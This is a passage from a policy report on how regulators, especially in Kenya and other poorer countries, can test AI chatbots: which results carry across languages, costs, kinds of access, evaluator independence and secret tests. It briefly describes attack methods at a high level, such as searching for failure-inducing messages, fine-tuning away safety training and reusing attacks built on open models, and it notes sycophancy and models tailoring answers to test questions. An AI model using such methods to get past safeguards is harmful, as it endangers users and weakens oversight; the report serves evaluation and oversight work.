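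A system can make the same mistakes in two countries and do much more harm in one of them. Suppose welfare agencies in two countries use the same software, and in each country it wrongly stops payments to 2,000 of 100,000 claimants. In the first country, claimants can appeal, and 80% of those wrongly cut off get their money back within a week, so 400 people suffer a lasting loss. In the second, there is no appeal, so all 2,000 do. A test of the software alone would find no difference, because its error rate is 2% in both countries. The same problem applies to any system that relies on people to catch its mistakes.

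AI tools can also fail where the records or services they rely on are missing. Software that warns doctors about drug allergies may work very well in a British hospital, where it can look up a patient's history. In a clinic that keeps its records on paper, it may find no allergy listed and give no warning. The Kiswahili chatbot could follow the textbook and tell a woman to call an ambulance when her district doesn't have one.

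Even the results that seem most universal can depend on a country's institutions. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an answer about biological materials may carry little risk where laws restrict access to them, and more where such controls are missing. The model's knowledge is the same in both places, but users can do more with it where the materials are easier to get.

The joint exercises and the language benchmarks can't measure any of this because they evaluate only the model's answer or the agent's simulated action. A country that corrects the language and content of a foreign test still won't learn from it whether its own clinics would catch a wrong dose.

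### Which results probably travel

Test results on a model's hacking skill probably carry over best. An evaluator can give the model a practice network and check whether it breaks in, which doesn't require a grader to interpret an answer in context. Weak performance in a local language offers little protection, because a criminal in Lagos can instruct the model in English.

A foreign test of a model's capabilities is best read as a minimum. As the Frontier Model Forum notes, some technical knowledge exists mainly in languages other than English, so a test in English alone may understate what a model can do. Refusals, however, vary with language and with the filters around the model, so the Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. A Kenyan regulator could accept a British finding that a model is able to attack a power company, but could not rely on British tests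 to show that it will refuse to do so in Kiswahili.

Serious failures are usually more likely than successes to carry over to another language or country. If a chatbot miscalculates a malaria dose from a child's weight in English, it would be rash to assume that it calculates the dose correctly in Kiswahili, whereas a chatbot that gets every dose right in English may still misunderstand a Kiswahili question. This is only a rule of thumb, since the Grok results are an exception for refusals, but it would let a regulator reject some products without running its own tests.

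For refusals, Zhang and colleagues offer a way to measure how much carries over. Their statistical model, adapted from the analysis of school exams, can be written roughly like this:

log-odds of a safe answer = α × [safety of the model in that language − (difficulty of the request in English + difficulty of the language + leftover)]

Here α measures how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones. The leftover is whatever makes a particular request unusually hard or easy to refuse in a particular language. If every leftover were zero, an evaluator could work out how hard a request is to refuse in Kiswahili from its difficulty in English and a single adjustment for the language.

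Some of the leftover differences were large, particularly for requests about physical crimes such as theft and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these differences, although severe mistranslations accounted for some of the most extreme cases. Paying for better translation would therefore fix some badly mistranslated questions, but it would not make English results carry over in general.

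The statistical model could still predict quite well which answers would be unsafe in a language left out of its data. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, it ranked them correctly about 87.5% of the time, compared with 94% when it had data from every language. But a regulator needs to know how many answers will be unsafe, which is harder to predict than how they rank.

### A study that could settle more of it

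A better study would take several health chatbots, some built on large models and some on small ones, and ask each of them about 600 questions in four versions:

| | English | Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|
| **British content** | The original question | A faithful translation |
| **Kenyan content** | The question with local medicines, clinics and habits | The same, as a Kenyan patient would ask it |

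Comparing the columns would show the effect of language, and comparing the rows the effect of content. With about 600 questions per version, the test would have a good chance of distinguishing a 2% rate of dangerous answers from a 5% rate. Three clinicians would grade each answer without knowing which product it came from or what grade an automated judge had given it. Comparing their grades with the automated ones would also show the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each language.

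The researchers would use each chatbot's English results to predict its Kiswahili grade, and would publish the predictions before anyone saw the actual grades. If the predictions came within two points for the large models but were far off for the small ones, Kenya could accept English results for the large models and require local tests for the small ones. The researchers would have to repeat the study with later models, because the same rule might not hold for them.

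Comparing institutions would require a different kind of study, because test questions can't show whether a nurse notices a chatbot's mistake. Researchers could follow the same chatbot in clinics in two countries, or in clinics with and without electronic records. Planting wrong answers would be unethical, so they would have to find real errors in the logs. If each group had 10,000 answers and 2% were wrong, researchers could trace 200 errors per group and count how often someone corrected the advice before the patient acted on it.

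## What does an evaluation cost?

A ministry that wants its own test of a health chatbot has to pay for building the test, running it, grading the answers, and repeating the work when the model changes. Published figures mostly cover running costs, probably because model providers send an itemised bill and nobody does the same for staff time. These figures can make a test look much cheaper than it is, or make computing look like most of the cost.

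### Building a test and running it

The best-known figures come from HELM, a 2022 Stanford comparison of 30 language models across 42 kinds of task. Dias reports that it took $38,001 in access fees for closed models and about 19,500 GPU-hours for open ones, or more than two years on a single GPU. Dias also reports that Google Cloud's GPU prices range from about $500 to $64,000 a month, so the cost of those hours depends heavily on the machine. At $2 an hour, they would cost $39,000, about as much as the access fees.

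AfroBench cost about $2,500 per commercial model, and a regulator with a few hundred questions would pay far less. HELM is a poor guide to the cost of testing one product because it involved more than 17 million queries.

Tests of AI agents vary more in cost, because an agent may work for minutes or days on one task. In one of the British institute's hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 had to build a tool for decoding a compiled program. This took about ten minutes and $1.73 in fees, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Long reasoning can be expensive even without tools. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a cost of about $3,000 per task for OpenAI's o3 model, at a high reasoning setting, on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI.

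The cost of running an evaluation may be only a small part of its total cost, as the British institute's hardest hacking test shows. The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from an outside security firm. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, broke in on all 12 attempts. The median cost was $168, compared with $429 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50.

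If $168 was typical, the 12 runs cost about $2,000. Building the evaluation must have cost many times that. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2024 British government study in which firms checking AI systems employed about 12,500 people and added about £1.01 billion to the economy, or roughly £81,000 ($105,000) per worker. At that rate, three people working for five months would cost about $130,000.

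Grading Zero Energy is cheap by comparison, because a program can check whether the model reached its target. But the cost of building it may not be spread over many models, because two have already solved it. The institute's chief executive said they had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". The institute can still use it to check whether weaker models or other companies' models have caught up, and AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test other developers' models. To measure further progress by the strongest models, the institute will need a harder network.

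A small budget can also change the result. If the institute had stopped every run at $50, it would have recorded mostly failures for a model that in fact succeeded every time. Gundlach and colleagues also found that scores on a test of PhD-level science questions rose only about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test constant. An evaluator who can't afford long runs should report the spending limit along with the score and not treat a failure under that limit as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

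### Why testing the newest model stays expensive

The price of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark fell by about 47% a quarter, according to Epoch AI's work summarised in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). For each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, Epoch tracked over time the cheapest model that reached the score. At that rate, the price after a year is about 8% of what it was, a 13-fold fall.

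In the main example, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on the same PhD-level science test in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The test has 198 questions, so the cost of a full run fell from about $59 to 8 cents.

How fast prices fall depends on the task and on how long ago models first reached the score. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. The price of reaching a score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score was new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The 13-fold average in Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) covers the period since 2023. Rougher evidence suggests a similar rate back to 2021.

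An evaluator usually can't take advantage of this, because they have to test the model the product uses. If the Nairobi company behind the Kiswahili health chatbot uses an expensive model, the regulator has to test that one, even if a cheaper model would score as well. Switching to a newer model may also raise the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a fixed level of performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while running the most advanced models became 3 to 18 times more expensive. The newest models were larger and produced more text while reasoning. The cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose.

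*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) separates these effects using 21,024 posted prices. Prices for the same model fell by only about 10% a year, while quality-adjusted prices fell by about half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens (the words or parts of words that providers charge for). Zhu's quality-adjusted fall is much smaller than Epoch's, probably because Zhu's index covers the whole market and Epoch tracks the cheapest option. It also depends on the choice of tests, since leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data changed the annual rate by two-thirds.

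Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that although models often need a lot of computing for newly solved tasks, the cost of any given ability then falls fast. Waiting a year could make it much cheaper to test today's best model, but patients would be using the untested model during that year.

Evaluators benefit fully from cheaper models when they can choose which model to use, as they can with an automated judge. A judge that was too expensive in 2025 may now have a cheap equivalent, but someone would have to check the new judge's grades again in each language.

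### A budget for one chatbot

Suppose Kenya's health regulator tests the chatbot with 400 prompts, each in English, Kiswahili and Somali. It sends each version three times, because the chatbot may answer differently each time. That gives 400 × 3 × 3 = 3,600 answers.

Advanced commercial models cost at least $10 per million output tokens in early 2026, according to Ireri and colleagues. For each English prompt, the model reads 3,000 tokens, mostly the company's instructions and passages from treatment guidelines, and produces 1,000, including its reasoning. If input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10, each answer costs 1.6 cents and the 1,200 English answers cost $19.20 in total.

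Languages other than English often need more tokens for the same meaning, because developers choose the word pieces mainly to suit the languages that dominate their data. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it published token counts for a short greeting in 20 languages. The greeting took 24 tokens in English and 45 in Telugu. With the previous way of splitting words, it had taken 27 in English and 159 in Telugu, so a developer can shrink the gap a lot by changing the method.

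If Kiswahili needs 1.5 times as many tokens as English and Somali needs twice as many, the answers in those languages cost $28.80 and $38.40. All 3,600 answers then cost about $86, compared with $58 if every language needed as many tokens as English. This probably overstates the difference, since the company may keep its instructions in English. A regulator should count the tokens in a few translated prompts before setting a budget. Adan and colleagues note that providers charge in dollars, so exchange rates matter too. If the Kenyan shilling lost a fifth of its value, the same bill would rise by a quarter in shillings.

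For each answer, an automated judge would read perhaps 2,000 tokens, including the question and scoring guide, and write 300. With the same allowance for language, grading all 3,600 answers would cost about $38.

Two nurses would each grade one answer to each prompt in each language, or 1,200 answers. At three minutes an answer, each nurse would need 60 hours. If nurses cost $10 an hour, the two would cost $1,200, about ten times the combined cost of the chatbot's answers and the judge. The regulator could then compare the nurses' grades with the judge's to see how far to trust the judge on the other 2,400 answers.

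The table adds the cost of building the test. We assume that writers and translators earn $10 an hour, as before, that an engineer earns $20, and that a tenth of the questions need replacing before each repeat.

| Item | Time or quantity | First test | Each repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking prompts | 400 prompts at 45 minutes | $3,000 | $300 |
| Translating and checking | 800 translations at 15 minutes | $2,000 | $200 |
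| Setting up the software | 80 hours at first, then 8 | $1,600 | $160 |
| Running the chatbot | 3,600 answers | $86 | $86 |
| Automated judge | 3,600 answers | $38 | $38 |
| Human grading | 120 hours | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| **Total** | | **$7,924** | **$1,984** |

Model fees make up less than 2% of the cost of the first test and about 6% of the cost of a repeat. If tokens cost five times as much, the fees would be about $620, or half the cost of grading. If nurses cost $3 an hour instead of $10, grading would cost $360, nearly three times the fees. So the finding that grading costs more than model fees doesn't depend much on the assumed prices, at least for a chatbot that gives short answers. That wouldn't hold for an agent that cost $168 per task, since 3,600 attempts would cost about $600,000.

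The table also assumes that the company lets the regulator's software send prompts to the chatbot. If staff had to type or paste every message into a phone, at one minute each, they would need another 60 hours.

Buying a computer would not save money here. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a machine that can run a mid-size open-weight model of 70 billion parameters costs $4,500 to $9,000, and that equipment for the largest models costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more, even second-hand. At $86 a test, a $9,000 machine would pay for itself only after more than 100 tests, not counting electricity and repairs. A regulator might still buy one to keep patients' messages off foreign servers or to preserve an exact copy of a model.

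### How many questions are enough

Since grading is expensive, the regulator will want to use as few questions as possible. If 10% of the answers to 400 independent prompts are bad, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.029

The true rate is therefore probably between about 7% and 13%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions:

| Prompts in one language | Margin of error at a 10% failure rate | Hours for two graders |
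|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 points | 10 |
| 400 | 2.9 points | 40 |
| 1,600 | 1.5 points | 160 |

These margins apply to each language separately, and the margin for comparing two products is wider. If two chatbots each answered their own set of 400 prompts and both failed about 10% of the time, the margin for the difference between them would be about 4.2 points. Giving both the same prompts usually narrows it, because neither can then do better just by getting easier questions.

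Asking each of 400 prompts three times gives the regulator less information than asking 1,200 different prompts once, because a chatbot that gets a malaria dose wrong once will often get it wrong again. If the correlation between repeated answers is 0.5, the 1,200 answers give about as much information as 600 single answers to different prompts. The margin of error then falls from 2.9 points to only 2.4, compared with 1.7 for 1,200 different prompts. Repeats are still useful for finding questions that the chatbot answers safely one time and dangerously another, and they save the expense of writing 800 more prompts.

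**Item response theory**, the kind of exam statistics that Zhang and colleagues adapted to study refusals, offers a way to shorten the test. A common version gives the chance of a good answer as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the chatbot's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong chatbots from weak ones. When θ equals b, the chance of a correct answer, P, is 50%. The information a question provides about ability is a² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when P is 50%. With the same a, a question the chatbot has a 50% chance of getting right provides about 25 times as much information as one it has a 99% chance of getting right.

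To use this, evaluators first give the full test to many chatbots and estimate a and b for every question. They then give the next chatbot a small set of informative questions, estimate its ability from its answers, and predict its score on the full test. tinyBenchmarks showed in 2024 that evaluators could use 100 well-chosen questions to estimate a model's score on a test of about 14,000 questions to within roughly two points on average.

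The method assumes that one underlying ability explains the answers, and that once this ability is known, success on one question doesn't help predict success on another. Health questions may break both assumptions. A chatbot can answer questions about malaria well and questions about contraception badly, and a single outdated guideline can make ten related answers wrong. The method also requires each question's difficulty to stay the same for new chatbots and in new languages, but the large residuals in Zhang and colleagues' model of refusals suggest that it often won't.

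Estimating the questions' difficulty also takes a lot of grading. Suppose 50 chatbots answer all 400 questions in Kiswahili and one nurse grades the 20,000 answers. At three minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours. Cutting later tests from 400 questions to 100 saves two graders a total of 30 hours per test, so the regulator would need to run about 33 tests to recover the time. A regional hub might run that many, but a small ministry probably wouldn't. There may also not be 50 Kiswahili health chatbots to calibrate the test on.

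A short test could also drop the most important questions. If every earlier chatbot correctly told a woman with heavy bleeding to go to hospital, the question would seem to provide almost no information. Yet one wrong answer should be enough to fail a new chatbot. The regulator should keep a fixed set of such questions and use the method only to choose the rest.

Stopping early needs no calibration. With a limit of 5% dangerous answers, the regulator could grade the first 100 and stop if at least 20 are dangerous. It would have to set this rule in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping at a convenient moment makes a wrong verdict more likely. A product that bad would take 10 hours of grading per language instead of 40, and the regulator could use the time saved on products that are harder to judge.

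### What cheaper tuberculosis tests left out

Donors have lowered the price of a medical test before. Xpert, the automated tuberculosis test, uses a disposable cartridge for each patient. In 2012 the American government, the Gates Foundation and Unitaid, an international health agency, agreed to pay its maker, Cepheid, $11.1 million. In return, Cepheid cut the price of a cartridge from $16.86 to $9.98 for public buyers in 145 poorer countries. Buyers saved $6.88 per cartridge, so the savings matched the payment after about 1.6 million cartridges, a number public buyers passed within a few years.

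The price then stayed at $9.98 for a decade. Campaigners led by Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, argued that a cartridge cost less than $5 to make and that buyers should pay $5. In 2023 Cepheid's parent company cut the price of the standard cartridge to $7.97 but kept a newer cartridge, which detects more kinds of drug resistance, at nearly $15. The first deal had lowered the price but included no automatic reductions as sales grew.

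Cartridges were also only part of the cost. Clinics needed a machine, which cost about $17,000 in its four-slot version, as well as repairs, yearly calibration, reliable electricity, trained staff and transport for samples. If a clinic spreads the price of the machine over five years and spends $3,000 a year on maintenance, the machine costs $6,400 a year. That adds about $2 to each test if the clinic runs 3,000 a year, but nearly $13, more than the price of the cartridge, if it runs 500. Even a well-used machine may not lead to more treatment, as the XTEND trial found in South Africa.

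Buyers of model access could copy the better parts of the 2012 deal by having one organisation negotiate for many regulators and publish the agreed price and the list of eligible countries. Unlike that deal, the contract could require the price to fall as use grows. It could also fix prices in local currency for a year and require old versions of a model to stay available long enough for a regulator to compare them with new ones.

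A discount on tokens alone would save little, though. If ten regulators each ran the chatbot test once, a 40% discount on the model and the judge would save them about $500 in total. Sharing the prompts could save far more. Writing ten separate sets would cost $30,000, while writing one common set would cost $3,000. Even if each regulator spent another $1,000 adapting the common set to local medicines and clinics, the group would save $17,000. The pool should therefore buy question-writing, translation and software maintenance together with model access.

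The calculation changes for expensive equipment and for agents. Ireri and colleagues suggest that African evaluators pool their demand for shared GPU clusters. Most regulators can't afford the $64,000 monthly price that Dias cites, but twenty of them could split it for $3,200 each. As with the tuberculosis machines, the saving depends on how much the cluster is used. If it stood idle for three weeks a month, the group would do better to rent it only for the week it needed, provided the supplier allowed that.

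### Is money the main obstacle?

The price of the model is not the main obstacle to testing one chatbot. Under these assumptions, the first test would cost less than $8,000, and a ministry may easily spend more than that on a conference. A full audit would cost more, but a basic test is cheap enough that cost alone can't explain why so few regulators run one.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard nevertheless call the shortage of audits a funding problem. Their own experience suggests that how regularly the money arrives matters as well as the amount. Eticas relied on scattered grants and its own limited resources, and funding conditions kept it from always using a consistent method. Credits that expire are no more reliable than scattered grants.

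A standing team costs more than the combined price of the tests it runs. Suppose a regulator employs a clinician, an engineer, a statistician and a language specialist for $30,000 each a year, including office costs. The team costs $120,000 a year and provides about 6,800 working hours. A first test takes about 700 hours and a repeat about 180, so the team could do five first tests and fifteen repeats in a year, with around 600 hours left for complaints and reading foreign reports. At the prices in the table, those twenty tests would cost about $69,000. The team costs about $51,000 more because its members' time is not fully used, their skills are not interchangeable, and they remain available in case a company replaces its model without warning.

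Some governments could easily find this money. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Brazil's AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than half of one percent for oversight. Half of one percent would be about $21 million, enough to employ dozens of such teams for several years at these pay rates. A poorer country with no comparable plan would probably need a donor, and the $120,000 a year could otherwise go to nurses' salaries.

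Money remains the main obstacle to building a test like Zero Energy. A country that wanted its own version would have to pay for months of specialist work, then pay again when the next model solved it. Reading the British institute's report is a much better use of a small budget. A donor with $360,000 could pay contractors for about 45 first tests or employ the four-person team for three years. The contractors would cover more products at the start, but the team could still test the chatbot after its underlying model had changed three times.

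## Who gets access to models and systems?

The $8,000 budget for testing the Kiswahili health chatbot was based on the assumption that the Nairobi company would let the regulator's software send messages to the chatbot. The company could refuse, and so could the American developer whose model it rents. Even testers who get access may see only part of the system, which limits what they can find out.

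### What each kind of access shows

| Access | What a tester could learn about the chatbot | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Which model it uses, and what the company says it has tested | Whether the documents are accurate |
| Black-box queries | How often it answers a given set of questions dangerously | Why it does so, and how it handles other questions |
| A version without safeguards | What the model says when no filter stops it | How well the filter works with real patients |
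| The model's internals | Whether unusual wording triggers failures, and whether safety training has only hidden a harmful ability | What happens to patients |
| Development records | What went into the training data, and what the developer's own tests found | How the finished product behaves today |
| Data about people affected | Whether patients took a wrong dose or went to hospital too late | Which part of the system was at fault |

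Evaluators can sometimes learn a lot about a model from documents alone. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires worked backwards from the published method of the model that predicted teenage pregnancy in Salta. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the researchers found contaminated training data and a biased database.

Removing the safeguards matters because a filter can hide how often a model gives dangerous answers. Suppose the chatbot's model gives a dangerous dose in 5% of its answers, and the company's filter blocks nine out of ten of those. A tester who sends 400 messages will see about two dangerous answers. But if patients use slang that gets half of the dangerous answers past the filter, the rate in real use will be 2.5%, five times the rate in the test. With the filter off, the tester would see the model's full 5% rate.

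With access to a model's internals, or *white-box access*, testers can use software to calculate how small changes to a message would affect the answer, and use this to search for messages that make the model fail. They can also train the model a little further, which sometimes brings back abilities that the developer tried to remove. Training on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training.

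### Is it enough to send questions?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more than sending a model messages and reading its replies. Testers can't try every possible message, so they can show that a failure exists but not that there are none. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached those answers.

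Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between black-box and white-box access with *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box tester could pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. A white-box tester could check whether the model's internal state records which of the two the user is. If it doesn't, that is much stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to suit the user's politics. They acknowledge, however, that methods for reading a model's internal state are still imperfect.

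*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box access and treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and gives direct evidence of what the system does. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs deeper access.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard go further and call the AI black box "largely a myth". They want auditors to focus on a system's effects on people. One of their examples is LibTech India, a research group that analysed tens of millions of wage payments under India's rural employment scheme and documented delays and rejected payments by caste.

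Their own audits support this only in part. They needed to know how the developers had built the child-welfare model to find out that it was scoring teenagers, who were missing from its training data. Outcome data also arrive after the harm, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that often nobody collects them.

The most useful kind of access depends on the danger. A regulator worried about wrong malaria doses would learn more from clinic records than from the model's parameters. The case for white-box access is strongest for dangers that should be assessed before any outcome data exists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

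### Who grants access now

Access to closed models depends mostly on the developer's consent, whether it comes through a voluntary arrangement with an AI safety institute, a paid account or free research credits.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to how they train, test and release models. The companies still choose which evaluators to let in. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they select. This is overstated, because government institutes also test models, though they too need the companies' cooperation.

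The European Union's AI Act requires developers to carry out evaluations and also provides for evaluations by the EU's AI Office and outside evaluators, according to *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024). The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about how qualified and independent those outside evaluators should be. In the United States, an Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

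A Kenyan regulator could read those summaries, but neither law gives it a right to test anything. It has more power over the Nairobi company, which does business in Kenya and controls the chatbot's instructions, filter, stored guidelines and conversation logs. The regulator could refuse approval until the company provides a test account and a copy of the chatbot with the company's filter switched off, though the American developer's safeguards would remain in place. Orembo mentions that Kenya's Communications Authority has set up a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI applications, which could be a good place to introduce such a condition.

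A government may also want an agreement with the developer itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that contracts for outside assessors cover four areas, which would suit a government too:

- access rights, so that the developer can't restrict access once a review is under way
- security, such as vetting staff, logging their activity and having them work on the company's devices
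- the evaluators' independence and conflicts of interest
- legal protection for the evaluators

The security terms can undermine independence, because a developer that controls the evaluators' laptops may also control their notes. A government should insist on keeping its own records and ask to keep its questions secret. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The staff expect this secrecy to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. If the method works more widely, a regional hub could reuse its Kiswahili questions for years without worrying that a developer had recorded them.

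### AEF-1 and who could meet it

Access doesn't make a test independent. Transluce's *Governance* lists a standard for that, called AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, founded the Forum and chairs it. As Adan and colleagues summarise the standard, a credible outside evaluation needs:

- technical access, at least to send the system any question and ideally to inspect its internals
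- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests
- enough time
- freedom to choose the scope and methods, and to decide how to present the results

A university team in Nairobi could probably meet these conditions for the Kiswahili chatbot. It would need an account that allows testing, about $120 for the chatbot's answers and an automated judge, and a few months of staff time. The team would have much more trouble meeting them for an unreleased model. Adan and colleagues note that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access, so it can't help a team that a developer has turned away.

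Regulators who never run a test could still use the standard to judge foreign reports. If a British report says that the testers had three days and that the developer edited the conclusions, a ministry in Malawi should give it less weight.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) names three early adopters, all American non-profits: Transluce, METR and SecureBio. It calls for more than AEF-1's minimum, including access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees and funding that continues even when evaluators reach unwelcome conclusions.

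Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds the standard too weak on conflicts of interest. The standard's checklist covers whether evaluators work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the test, but not whether they did so the year before or hope to the year after. In one METR assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but the form was still marked "No". METR seems to have disclosed the talks in its report, though the checklist didn't require it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

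Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop evaluators from softening their findings to get invited back. This could be a bigger problem for a Kenyan team than for METR. A well-known evaluator that loses access to one company's models can test another's, and the first company may face awkward questions about why the evaluator left, but few people outside Kenya would notice if a university in Nairobi lost its account.

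Stricter rules on past employment would also be harder to follow in a small country. If only five people can evaluate a medical chatbot in Kiswahili, three of them may have worked for the company that makes it. Excluding those three could make the test worse. Kenya could instead require them to disclose that work and have someone without ties to the company check their grading.

### Protection for uninvited testers

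People also test AI systems without asking the company. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. This has led to proposals for a *safe harbour*, a guarantee that people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules won't be punished for it. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that workshop participants called for legal safe harbours for outside evaluators.

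Suppose a patients' group sends the chatbot 200 messages about overdoses to see whether it directs people to emergency care. The developer's software might wrongly flag this as abuse and close the account. The Nairobi company might threaten to sue when the group publishes its results. A safe harbour would help with both problems only if it bound both companies. An American law or a promise by the developer wouldn't stop the Nairobi company from suing in a Kenyan court.

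A safe harbour would probably help journalists and patients' groups more than regulators, who can have powers of their own. But it only protects people who can already access the system, so it wouldn't help someone who wants to examine a welfare algorithm that runs on a ministry's computers.

### When a government or the law is in the way

Amnesty International wanted to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links records in different databases when they appear to belong to the same person. If such a system confuses two people with similar names, it may list one person's car or income under the other's name. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Amnesty couldn't get access to the system, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead.

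A court can sometimes force a government to open a system to examination. In Buenos Aires, two civil-society groups brought a constitutional challenge against a facial recognition system that the city could legally use only to find fugitives. The court ordered technical examinations, which showed that the system had run searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list. The examiners found this from the search records, without needing the model's parameters. The court then declared the system unconstitutional. Few patients' groups could afford such a case, though, and it requires a court willing to rule against the government.

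Data protection law can obstruct even a willing evaluator. To comply, AICE Africa had to add blockchain cryptography to its costly methods for keeping data on local devices. Dias says that anonymising the data could have protected privacy equally well for a fraction of the cost. That may not be true of health conversations, since a patient's village, age and rare disease can identify her without her name. The regulator could avoid much of the problem by testing with invented messages, but it would still need real conversations to find out what patients ask.

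Some of those conversations may be stored in the United States, where the Electronic Communications Privacy Act stops companies from handing them to foreign authorities without a treaty or special agreement. Dias says the law also covers photos, videos and documents stored online, and has already caused difficulties in court cases in many countries.

This law doesn't stop a Kenyan regulator from sending its own questions to an American model and keeping the answers. The law matters when a patient has received a wrong dose and the regulator wants the original conversation. The simplest solution may be to require the Nairobi company to keep logs in Kenya, where the regulator can request them under Kenyan law. The patient could also hand over the messages on her phone.

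### What a downloaded model makes possible

Researchers can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. A laboratory in Kampala can download one, keep a fixed copy, examine its internals, train it further and repeat the test a year later. The developer can't see the test questions or cut off access. Dias expects these models to help developing countries build cheaper products and rely less on foreign vendors.

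Testing an open model can even help with testing closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used messages that researchers had first designed against open models. Both models are now old, and this method may work less well on their successors. But the laboratory could still find messages that expose weak points in a downloaded model and then try them on the commercial one.

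A good result on the downloaded copy leaves three things untested:

- **The product.** The copy lacks the Nairobi company's filter, guidelines and any further training, so the laboratory needs the company's version as well.
- **The training data.** Developers often release a model's parameters without the data. The laboratory then can't check whether its test questions were in there, or whether the medical advice came from old textbooks.
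- **Other people's versions.** Anyone can remove the safeguards and pass the model on. Dias therefore wants closer checks on how developers handle training data and keep track of downloads.

If a regulator approved only chatbots built on open-weight models, which are easier to inspect, Kiswahili-speaking patients could end up with less safe chatbots. The small open models in the AfriGuard tests did far worse in African languages than OpenAI's closed model. It would make more sense to ask for open weights only where an open model does about as well as a closed one in the patients' language.

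### Which tests should stay secret

Some tests are dangerous to share. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain expert knowledge of which steps are hard, and a successful answer could explain how to do them. A cyberattack test may include working methods for breaking into real software. Every extra copy of a test could leak, and a model without safeguards is also a target for theft. Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that outside evaluators already faced significant limits on access, and that stricter security would make access harder.

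Most of what a health or welfare regulator needs carries no such risk. A question about the right dose of malaria medicine for a ten-kilogram child wouldn't help a terrorist. According to AISI, the British institute, when members of the Network discussed what evaluators should share, they saw a tension between openness and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. They thought this was probably less of a problem for ordinary abilities, such as those that public benchmarks measure.

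Countries with few resources can take part in the dangerous tests without holding copies of them. Casper and colleagues describe software that lets auditors run white-box tests while the model stays on the developer's machines. In another method, auditors develop their tests on a mock model, and the finished tests are then run on the real one. Auditors can also work at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear sites. Similarly, a Kenyan biologist could join a British team for a month and learn to judge its reports without taking the test questions home.

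If a regulator finds a Kiswahili message that makes a chatbot write convincing mobile-money scams, publishing the message would help scammers, but keeping it from other regulators would leave their countries exposed. The regulator could publish how often the chatbot complied, and send the exact wording only to the developer and to regulators in countries where people use the chatbot.

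## Can harm be detected after release?

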